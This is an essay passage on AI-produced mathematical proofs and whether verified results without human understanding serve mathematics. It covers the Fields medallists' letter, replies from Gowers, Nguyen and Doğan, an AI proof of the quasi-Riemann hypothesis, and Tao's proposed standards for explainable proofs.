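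Two months earlier, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had explained why this matters to them in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). The declaration, which Tao signed and posted on September 11, describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a reliable sign of new insight, because people could hardly do it without new ideas. Other mathematicians then spent years simplifying those ideas until a student could learn them from a textbook. The signatories fear that a rapid supply of true-or-false verdicts will disrupt this process. De Toffoli and Duede emphasise in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that when people can follow a proof, a reader can also, in principle, go through it alone and believe the theorem without taking anyone's word for it.

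Not all mathematicians rank understanding first. Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but describes a spectrum from mathematicians who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026). He calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" and points out that mathematicians already build on theorems they have not fully understood. In the other response, M. Levent Doğan agrees that mathematics is about understanding but notes that universities have long rewarded people for the number of results they publish.

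An earlier AI proof helps distinguish the benefits of knowing that a result is true from the added benefits of understanding it. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI announced 377 mathematical results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that number theorists had begun to analyze the proof within two weeks. Maksym Radziwiłł, whose own techniques the proof had used, said that the vast majority of the full hypothesis's consequences already follow from the weaker version. Nguyen's argument suggests that mathematicians can draw those consequences just from knowing that the theorem is true.

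Experts had long expected that a proof would need new concepts, and they had to read this one to learn that it connected ideas they already knew. That gives them some idea of where else to look, and they can try the same connections on other problems. A verdict of "true" would not have helped them do either. Understanding a verified result therefore greatly expands what people can do next, even though it adds little to their confidence in the result.

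Tao suggests that authors should publish a result only if they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it, a standard that resembles teach-back. He also suggests that a proof no human can explain should count as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it. This standard would be too strict for an engineer who only needs to know that code is safe, but it suits a field in which each generation learns from the previous one's explanations.

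A separate model can write the explanation, as in the decoupled prover-verifier game, so the search for proofs can avoid the legibility tax. Expert attention is then the scarce resource. Tao expects verified proofs to accumulate faster than anyone can write them up readably, so mathematicians will have to choose which ones to understand. A developer who wanted to reward good mathematical explanations would need those same experts to read them, and would have to test whether the experts could use the method on a problem that the proof did not solve.
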